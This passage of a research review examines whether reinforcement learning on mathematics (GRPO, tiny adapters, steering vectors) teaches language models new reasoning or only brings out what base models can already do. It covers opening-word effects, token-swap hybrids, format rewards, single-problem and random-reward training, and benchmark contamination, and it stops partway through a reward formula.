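Power sampling did not match GRPO on hard problems. A match would have been strong evidence that training only makes the base model's likely answers more likely, but the failure doesn't show that GRPO taught the model something new. Power sampling favours likely answers whether or not they are correct, while reinforcement learning favours correct answers, even ones the base model rarely gives. So an ability that the base model rarely uses could be easy to bring out with rewards but impossible to bring out with power sampling.

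### Do small adapters show the same pattern?

Most of Yue and colleagues' evidence came from mathematics models that Zeng and colleagues trained with full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' training settings include no adapter either. These results may not apply to a 13-parameter update, which is far less able to improve a model on some problems while making it worse on others. Rottman and colleagues found that lower-rank adapters kept a model closer to its starting point, which might also preserve more of the variety in its outputs.

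But a tiny update could reduce variety in a simpler way, by acting like a lower temperature. Much of the gain that Kulkarni and colleagues found with small updates resembled this effect. A lower temperature makes rare answers rarer, which can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Comparing the pass@k curves of a tiny adapter, a fully fine-tuned model and the base model at several temperatures would show how much of the gain goes beyond the effect of temperature.

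## What does a small update change in the model and its answers?

A small update might do more than act like a lower temperature. To look for other effects, researchers have trained updates simple enough to trace from layer to layer, and have compared a model's word choices before and after reinforcement learning. With both methods, they found that a good part of the gain can come from how an answer begins. Much of the rest comes from word choices scattered through the answer.

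### Steering vectors trained with rewards

A model keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called its internal state, and every layer adds to the numbers in it. A steering vector is a list of the same length that a program adds to the state after a given layer, using the same vector for every token and every question.

Researchers usually calculate steering vectors by comparing a model's internal states on contrasting prompts. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead used RLVR to train one vector per layer, keeping all the original weights fixed. This method trains 43,008 parameters in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 131,072 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13 in TinyLoRA and 3 million in a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

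The table shows accuracy in percent when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

| Dataset and model | No training | Full fine-tuning | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
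| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The steering vectors produced most of the gain in all eight cases, but in five of them they fell 5 to 7 points short of full fine-tuning. LoRA narrowed all five gaps, though on Llama-3.1-8B it still trailed full fine-tuning by 2 to 3 points. LoRA has an advantage because the amount it adds depends on the input, while a steering vector adds the same thing for every input.

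The table makes the vectors look better than they are, for two reasons. On MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with full fine-tuning than with either small update. This suggests that the settings for full fine-tuning were poor, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range. The scores near zero are also misleading, because the checker accepted only answers in a specified format. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 52% on GSM8K for the same untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, using greedy decoding and a language model as the grader.

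### Can a vector only amplify what is already there?

Sinii and colleagues assume, without testing it, that a steering vector can strengthen features the model already has but cannot create new ones. If that is right, a vector that matches full fine-tuning shows that the base model already had the skill.

A vector that never changes cannot store the answer to a particular question, and it can affect the text only through computations in the frozen weights. But it can do more than strengthen or weaken what the model already computes. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input always lies between −3 and −1, the unit has no effect on the base model's text. A vector that adds 4 to the input makes the unit output a number between 1 and 3, so a distinction that the model used to discard now affects its answers.

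A steering vector therefore has to reuse computations the model's weights can already perform, but like other small updates, it might combine those computations in a new way. Whether trained vectors do this depends on what they change inside the model.

Sinii and colleagues tried to interpret each vector by finding the tokens whose stored directions were most similar to it. In the instruction-tuned Llama, a vector in an early layer was most similar to programming terms and proper names, one in a middle layer to words such as "correctness" and "precision", and one near the end to connectives such as "because" and "therefore". This fits the idea that the vectors encourage careful, connected reasoning. However, the method doesn't account for what later layers do to the vector, and another language model grouped the tokens into topics, so these labels are suggestive at best.

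### One vector in one layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) made the question easier to study by training only one vector in one layer. They repeated this for the different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested each result on six sets of mathematics problems. The average scores below come from sampling at temperature 1, except in the second row. The single vector is in layer 16 for Qwen and layer 9 for Llama, counting from zero.

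| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training, sampled | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| No training, greedy decoding | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector in a middle layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| One vector in every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

A single vector of 3,584 numbers recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning on Qwen. As in other experiments with small updates, part of the gain needs no training. Greedy decoding alone supplies about a third of it on Qwen and two thirds on Llama.

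Vectors in most layers worked about equally well, so the effect of an early vector might turn into the vector that training finds in a later layer. Sinii and colleagues tested this by tracking how each vector changed the states in later layers. The change kept a fairly consistent direction from token to token, but it was almost at right angles to the vectors trained in those layers. By the final layer, most vectors had produced similar changes, but the vector trained in the last layer itself pushed the state in a very different direction.

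That last vector is the easiest to understand, because no layer remains to process it. The model computes token probabilities by comparing its final state with a stored direction for each token, so the vector directly makes tokens with similar directions more likely. In Qwen, the closest match was "To", and on 1,000 problems the vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer.

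Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" after each prompt. This raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, which they put at about 75% of the gain from the last-layer vector. An answer that begins with "To" probably goes on to explain how to find the result instead of stating one immediately. Llama's last-layer vector also favoured an opening word, "Step", but more weakly. With greedy decoding, the word alone beat the vector, probably because the vector keeps acting on every later token, where it no longer helps.

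The next-to-last vector raised Qwen's average to 36.9, compared with 29.4 for the last one. Only one layer processes it, and that layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. When Sinii and colleagues added the vector after the attention part, more than half of the gain remained. They recovered the rest by feeding the vector into one of the paths through which attention copies information between tokens.

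This path does not depend on which tokens the model attends to. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens, with weights that sum to one, so adding the same constant at every token just adds that constant to the average. The vector therefore acts almost entirely through the feed-forward part and directly on the output. Besides "To", it made words that continue a solution more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", along with symbols that begin a new line or a code comment. In Llama, about 70% of the gain bypassed attention, but no single path explained the rest.

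If vectors work by using directions that pretraining created, they should also work in closely related models. Sinii and colleagues tested this by swapping full sets of vectors between the pretrained-only, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same models, and 13 of 14 swaps helped. Vectors from the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but those from the instruction-tuned 7B model gave its mathematics version only 5%. The one swap that didn't help, from the 7B mathematics model to the instruction-tuned version, made performance worse. Related models evidently share some of the relevant directions, but later training can change the effect of using them.

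### Reading a rank-1 adapter

A rank-1 LoRA adapter is also simple enough to inspect, because it computes a single number for each matrix and token, which shows where in a text it is active. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used this to study Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained their adapter with SFT on 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, so its patterns may differ from those that reinforcement learning would produce.

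The adapter recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on the 2024 AIME, 86% on MATH500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. It covered 448 matrices and produced one number for each at every token. Some of these numbers were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to the word "Wait" and another that responded to single-letter variables and exponents. A language model examined the examples that activated each number most strongly and judged 22% of the numbers to have one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary units in the model. Separating the numbers into roughly 2,000 finer patterns raised that share to 62%.

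The feed-forward layers mattered most, as they did for the next-to-last steering vector. The adapter still improved on the original model without its attention parts, but it did badly without its feed-forward parts, scoring below the original on one of the three tests.

These patterns show when the adapter is active, but not what effect that activity has. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. They often needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see any effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and backtrack repeatedly. A signal that appears next to "Wait" may therefore help produce careful checking or only accompany it.

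### How much depends on the opening words?

The effect of "To" suggests a simple experiment in which one chooses the first words of an answer and lets the untrained model write the rest. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, selected openings without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write, sampled 16 answers with each opening to each of 30 problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often.

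For the pretrained-only version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the best opening was a full stop and two line breaks followed by "Okay". These two tokens raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For the pretrained-only version of Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about as high as reinforcement learning did.

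Reinforcement learning on its own raised the probability of these openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens. When training runs began with the opening already in place, training added little. Longer answers cannot explain the whole effect, because some other openings lowered Olmo's accuracy even though they made its answers about twice as long as "Okay" did.

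"Okay" seems to help with mathematics because Olmo had learned, late in its pretraining, from synthetic examples of reasoning, 83% of which began with that word. Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated 10 billion tokens of this training after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. Beginning an answer with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on MATH500 in the model trained on the original data and 37.2% in the model trained on the edited data, almost as much as "Okay" (38.3%).

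The word works only by leading the model to write like the examples that followed it in the training data. This is strong evidence for elicitation, and it also identifies where the ability came from. Calling Olmo "pretrained only" is misleading because its pretraining included thousands of worked examples of reasoning, which may have taught it what reinforcement learning later brings out.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect on harder problems with a different model. Their trained version of Qwen3-4B usually began its answers with "Alright" and a statement that it had a problem to solve. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. In more than half of all cases, "Alright" replaced "To", the opening that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the best first word depends on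 what a particular model has learned to write after it.

Harder problems alone may not explain the difference between 35% and a full match, because the opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to its trained version's level on the 2024 AIME. The trained models also differed. Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained theirs for 300 steps on MATH, while Zhang and colleagues selected a model after 460 steps on a larger and harder dataset. An opening recovers a smaller share of the gain if training has also improved more of what follows it.

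### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To find out what happens after the opening, Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. Each step works as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far, and each names its most probable next token.
2. If they agree, the base model samples the next token in the usual way.
3. If they disagree, the hybrid writes the trained model's token.

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and scored 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone. It recovered 90.5% of the gain, with an uncertainty range of 77% to 109%. The choices after the opening contributed 5.2 points, more than the 3.2 points from "Alright".

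A high recovery is partly expected, because the hybrid's answers are close to what the trained model would write with greedy decoding. Where the two models share the same most likely word, the hybrid usually writes it, and everywhere else it writes the trained model's most likely word. The more important result is that the models' most likely words differ only 4% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran a control that also began with "Alright" but used the base model's top choice at each disagreement. This control reached only 14.7%, so most of the later gain came from the trained model's choices rather than from avoiding random ones.

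Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, made a similar swap with greedy decoding throughout and reported that it reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. They treat this as proof that the swapped tokens cause the gain, but the result was nearly guaranteed. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so using the trained model's pick wherever the two models differ produces the same answer as using it everywhere.

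A better test limits the number of swaps and then lets one model finish alone. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions, one from Zeng and colleagues and a stronger one trained with the DAPO recipe. They also ran the test in reverse, putting base-model tokens into the trained model's answers. The table gives the average number of tokens they had to change per answer and the resulting accuracy.

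| Trained version and test | Trained tokens put into base answers | Accuracy | Base tokens put into trained answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, AIME 2024 | 38 | 8% → over 25% | 29 | 26% → about 8% |
| Zeng, AIME 2025 | 13 | 5% → over 14% | 31 | 13% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 | 8% → over 44% | 173 | 45% → about 8% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 | 5% → over 33% | 181 | 32% → under 4.5% |

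Accuracy rose or fell steadily with the number of swaps, and even the first few had a measurable effect. A swapped token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can alter everything that follows. Most swaps looked harmless to a human reader, and often either token would have made sense.

The trained models rarely produced a token that was unlikely under the base model. At the positions that changed most, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. For the model from Zeng and colleagues, the figure was over 90%. SFT changed the token probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

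In the DAPO model, about 5% of the top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, while the weaker trained model had almost none. If the same share applies to the 280 swapped tokens, each answer contains about 14 tokens that the base model would hardly ever have chosen. Meng and colleagues suggest that promoting these unlikely tokens may help explain why the DAPO model performs better. Akgül and colleagues state that they found no such tokens outside the base model's top five, but in their own table, 0.01% to 0.12% of all tokens fall outside it, which can amount to several in a long answer.

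### The right word in the wrong place

Trained reasoning models are known for writing "Wait" and then checking their work. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. If the word itself improves reasoning, inserting it into the base model's answers should help.

Inserting "Wait" into the base model's answers lowered its accuracy. One rule inserted it whenever the model began a new section right after a formula, a place where the trained model often paused. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. This reduced accuracy to 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. When "Wait" was forced after "Alright", only 0.3% of answers were correct.

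Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that the effect of "Okay" also depends on its position. It raised accuracy on MATH500 to about 70% in the first or second paragraph, but reduced accuracy from 38% to between 23% and 30% in paragraphs three to six.

On one AIME problem, a "Wait" from the trained model led the hybrid to correct its answer. The problem asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation whose solutions fall into two families. The hybrid counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other and added them to get 118. The base model would have started a new section at that point, but the trained model supplied "Wait" and the hybrid went on to check for overlap. It found one pair in both families and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of the check, although it had failed this problem in all 16 of its own attempts.

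In another problem, the trained model's "Wait" introduced a justified doubt about where the diagonals of a rhombus lie. The hybrid kept the doubtful assumption anyway and got the wrong answer, so a pause doesn't help if the model can't use it.

Such pauses also made up little of the difference. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, only 2.6% of the replacements were openings or words of doubt. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody has yet explained which of those matter.

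### Why does the hybrid solve more problems than either model?

With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, the base model 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The ranking was the same for the larger Qwen3-8B, where the hybrid solved 72.5%, the base model 68.3% and the trained model 66.8%.

The trained model's pass@256 understated the value of its word choices, which helped solve additional problems when the base model wrote the surrounding text. This fits poorly with the view that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. One argument for that view is that trained models lose their lead over base models when both get many attempts. But the trained model's poor result at 256 attempts may reflect a loss of variety more than a lack of useful choices. Across 16 attempts, it began its answers in only 3.2 different ways, compared with 9.7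 for the hybrid and 15.6 for the base model.

The same result is weak evidence that training created new abilities. The hybrid runs two models at every step, and its base model wrote 96% of the text. The hybrid scored 5.9 points higher than the base model alone, but the margin of error runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the lead could be due to chance. Its lead over the trained model is more certain, but some of it may come from lucky guesses, because varied answers are more likely to include a correct one.

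Zhang and colleagues also tested whether choosing one model for each attempt would work as well as the hybrid. They picked the trained model 92% of the time and the base model otherwise, which matched the hybrid's accuracy with one attempt. With 256 attempts, this mixture solved only 61.5% of the problems, so combining the models within an answer had an effect that switching between them from one answer to the next did not reproduce.

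### Learning when to use an existing method

The experiments with "Wait" suggest that a trained model has learned when to do something that the base model can already do. Venhoff and colleagues tested this idea more directly. Instead of borrowing words from the trained model, they borrowed its timing:

1. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's answers into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, using a small neural network that finds recurring patterns in the model's internal states.
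2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model behave in that way.
3. While the base model wrote an answer, the trained model read along. Whenever the two preferred different next tokens, its internal state determined which vector to apply.

Venhoff and colleagues tried this on nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the four pairs whose second model came from reinforcement learning alone, the steered base model recovered 76% of the gain on average across three sets of mathematics problems, and it needed steering at only 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, they report 11%, a figure that seems to include one model trained with both methods. Without that model, the average is about 8%.

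The fairest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with reinforcement learning, which scored 95.8% on MATH500, and one with SFT, which scored 97.5%. Steering the base model with vectors found for the reinforcement learning model raised its score from 61% to 82%, while vectors found for the SFT model raised it only to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to rely on steps that the base model can be steered into, while SFT on another model's solutions may teach steps that the base model lacks. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may instead be worse at finding vectors for the SFT models.

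Both the kind of step and its timing mattered. Applying a random kind of step reduced recovery on two of the models from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When steering was applied at random positions, the smaller model did slightly worse than with no steering, and recovery on the larger one was 28%.

Steering also recovered less of the gain in large models than in small ones, which the 76% average doesn't show. On MATH500, it recovered 95% and 83% of the gain for the two smallest models, but only 50% and 60% for the 7B and 32B models. Steering therefore leaves up to half of the larger models' gain from reinforcement learning unexplained.

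### Does a small change contain nothing new?

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among things a model can already do and does not teach it new capabilities. Their conclusion combines two claims: that training changes few word choices, and that those changes contain no new knowledge. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the second does not follow from it.

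A beginner and a master at chess might consider the same five moves in every position and agree on the best one most of the time. The master wins because of the few positions where they disagree. The master knows more than the beginner, even though every winning move was on the beginner's list.

A long answer can likewise consist entirely of plausible words and still be one that the base model would almost never write. If the base model gave each of 280 changed words a probability of one half, the chance of it choosing all of them would be about 1 in $10^{84}$. Its chance of solving the problem would be higher, because many other answers would also be correct.

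Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's own uncertainty was a very good predictor of where training had changed the probabilities most. Given one such position and one other, a predictor that used only the base model's probabilities ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. But none of their methods that relied on the base model alone could find the right word for those positions. The trained model could do so on problems it had not seen in training, so it must have acquired some general way of choosing words.

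That could still be a simple preference, such as checking a total before reporting it, which the base model already follows in some of its answers. Akgül and colleagues provide evidence that the choices are at least easy to learn. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, sampled 20 answers from the base model to each of 50 problems that it sometimes solved. It then trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on the words the model was uncertain about, making them more likely if they came from correct answers and less likely if they came from wrong ones, while keeping the probabilities of all other words close to the base model's. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised MATH500 accuracy from 58.6% to 70.6% for about $5.

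The ReasonMaxxer paper describes its method as free of reinforcement learning, but the main formula is a policy gradient applied to one fixed batch of answers. The results show that about 1,000 right-or-wrong verdicts can be enough for a large gain. The claim that the method matches full reinforcement learning is less secure. In the paper's tests, ReasonMaxxer averaged 47.2% on six benchmarks and the Qwen2.5-7B model from Zeng and colleagues averaged 41.0%, but Zeng and colleagues had reported 55.2% for the same model on the same benchmarks.

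*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training as a shift in how often a model uses each reasoning strategy, and proves that such a shift can increase or reduce the number of problems the model solves in a limited number of attempts. Better selection among strategies the model already has could therefore extend what it can do in practice.

The token experiments found small changes in the text, but they have not yet been run on the smallest updates, because the models they used were trained without restricting training to a few parameters. Training the last-layer steering vector, which has 3,584 numbers, mainly taught the model to favour a good first word. It is unknown whether a model with only 13 trained parameters can also learn some of the later choices, which depend on what it has just written. Someone could find out by using such a model to supply the tokens in Zhang and colleagues'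 hybrid and comparing the result with the effect of its first word alone.

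## How much of the gain is answer format or test questions seen before?

In some experiments, answer format or previously seen test questions account for most of the gain. A program usually grades mathematics tests by reading the final answer from a set place in the output, so a model can score higher by learning to put its answer there or to finish before it reaches the length limit. Some models' pretraining data also included test problems, which the models can reproduce from memory. Both effects are large for the Qwen2.5 models used in most studies of small updates, but neither accounts for all of the gain from training with correct rewards.

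### Losing points without a wrong answer

If a grading program can read a share $r$ of a model's answers, and a share $a$ of those are correct, the model scores $r \times a$. A model that solves 60% of problems but gives a readable answer only half the time scores 30%. Training that makes every answer readable would double this score, even if the model solved no more problems.

The pretrained-only models that start near 1% on GSM8K are an extreme case. Sinii and colleagues used a strict format check and found that full fine-tuning improved Qwen2.5-1.5B by 78 points. Venhoff and colleagues measured a baseline of 52% with greedy decoding and a more lenient grader, which would reduce the gain to 27 points.

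Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, scored the same stored answers with two programs to isolate the effect of grading. One accepted only answers put in a box with a LaTeX command, and the other also accepted answers stated in the text. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points under the first program and 9.8 under the second. On one question, both the base model and the trained model chose B, but only the trained model put the letter in a box.

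Lyu took four 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and repeated this on three multiple-choice tests in other subjects. The average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. When language models replaced the second program in reading the answers, format's share was 77%. The share was only 2% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the DAPO recipe, whose base model already used the box when asked. The 82% also depends on Lyu's choice of graders and prompts, so we can't use it to work out how much of any published gain came from format.

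On GSM8K and MATH500, Lyu found almost no such effect, because both base and trained models put 96% to 97% of their readable answers in a box. But regrading can recover only answers that a model states, and some responses never reach one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that about 40% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH500 ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Only 60% of the Qwen model's responses contained a box. A language model that looked for a correct answer anywhere in the text scored it at 35.8%, almost the same as the ordinary grader's 36.0%. More lenient grading would therefore not have raised this model's score, though learning to finish its responses could.

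### Rewarding any readable answer

To test how much a model gains from learning to finish, Wang and colleagues rewarded every answer the grading program could read, correct or not. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 problems with this format reward and, separately, with the usual reward for correct answers. The last column gives the gain from the format reward as a share of the gain from the usual reward.

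| Test | No training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| AMC23 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% | 79% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 68% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 15% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 22% |

The format reward produced most of the gain on three tests, but much less of it on Minerva Math and AIME. The AIME percentages are rough because each contest has only 30 problems. Still, the table suggests that format matters most on problems the model could already solve if it finished its answers.

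Other results point to a gain beyond format. In a run with the correctness reward, the share of MATH500 answers given in a box reached 97% by step 60, when accuracy was 69.8%. Accuracy rose to 74.0% by step 1,860, although the share in a box fell slightly. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model for confidence in its answers, without checking them. In the paper's tests, this method generally did better than a format reward across several datasets and model sizes.

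### Training on a single problem

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just one problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. With the best problem they found, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on all 1,209 problems. Its average accuracy over six tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on the full set.

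In one of the most effective training problems, the model had to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could nearly always do every step except the last, calculating the cube root of 2,048. The answer key gave 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Within 100 training steps the model almost always gave the expected answer, but its test scores kept improving for more than a thousand steps. By step 1,860, it was filling its solutions to the training problem with meaningless text in several languages but still scored 74% on MATH500.

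A single problem can hardly teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the ability. Their control experiments suggest that much of the gain came from changing how the model writes its answers:

- Training on the cube root alone gave 65.4% on MATH500, about the same as the format reward.
- With an answer key that the model never matched, the sail problem gave 64.4%.
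- Training for 20 steps with no reward at all, only a term that encourages more varied output, gave 63.4%.
- With the wrong answer 4, which the model could learn to give, accuracy reached only 57.0%.

Training on the full sail problem with a nearly correct answer therefore raised the model's score by roughly 10 points more than training without any useful reward could. These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the versions that did best on the tests.

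On a larger model, a prompt achieved nearly as much as training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the same problem raised it to 79.2%, so the gain from the prompt was 87% as large as the gain from training. Four standard examples from Qwen's developers raised accuracy only to 59.2%, which shows that a prompt baseline depends heavily on the choice of prompt.

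On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem raised MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 45.8%, but ten steps without any reward raised it to 47.8%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single math problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem works better than existing ones.

### Random and incorrect rewards

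*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further and trained models with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The table shows the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers that matched the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
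| Answers that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 points |
| Answers with something in a box | 13.8 points |

A wrong answer key can still provide useful information. Shao and colleagues chose wrong answers that the model often gave, many of which were close to the correct ones. To match one, the model had to finish its answer and usually get much of the reasoning right. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement they produce must come from what the model already does and from the training algorithm.

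These gains hardly appeared in other model families. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, although OLMo improved clearly with correct ones. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewards other than correctness changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended.

### Solving problems in code

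Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing Python code more often in its answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It solved 60.9% of the problems where it used code and 28.0% of the others. After training with random or incorrect rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers.

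If the model had used code for every problem and kept the same 60.9% success rate, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards. Making it begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, which fits other evidence that the best opening words depend on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B usually gave worse answers when it used code, and training improved it by making it use code less.

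Code was only one cause of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers still worked just as well on MATH500. They suggest that less repetition may also have helped. The model is also very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised its MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did.

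### How can a random reward change a model in a useful direction?

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards should push each token up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability, upsets this balance:

1. While a token's probability stays within 20% of its starting value, upward and downward pushes cancel out on average.
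2. If the probability rises by more than 20%, clipping removes further upward pushes but keeps the downward ones, which tend to bring it back.
3. If the probability falls by more than 20%, only the upward pushes remain.

A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can move past either limit, so training pulls it back from both sides. A token that starts at 0.85 can't pass the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take its probability above 1. It can only pass the lower limit, and clipping then pushes it up. On average, random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

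When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer improved the model reliably, although some runs improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

Other researchers disagree. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes a competing study in which the effect of clipping was too small to guide training and random rewards also helped some models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the model's strength. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. The experiments differed in prompts, models and clipping settings, so they don't settle the question.

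### Completing test questions from memory

Training could also strengthen a habit of reciting memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models only the first part of a test problem and asking them to continue. One problem was cut off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which concerns the powers of $2^{24}$, word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7.

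The table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC23 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems. Chance could not produce these results, and the sharp drop on newer tests makes it very likely that Qwen's pretraining data included the older problems. This contamination is hard to avoid because problems and their solutions appear on many websites.

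Wu and colleagues then tried random and incorrect rewards on problems that no model could have seen. They generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of each length. The answers often had many decimal places, so the usual right-or-wrong reward would almost always have been zero. Instead, the reward for an answer $a$ depended on its distance from the correct value $b$:

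$$R = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

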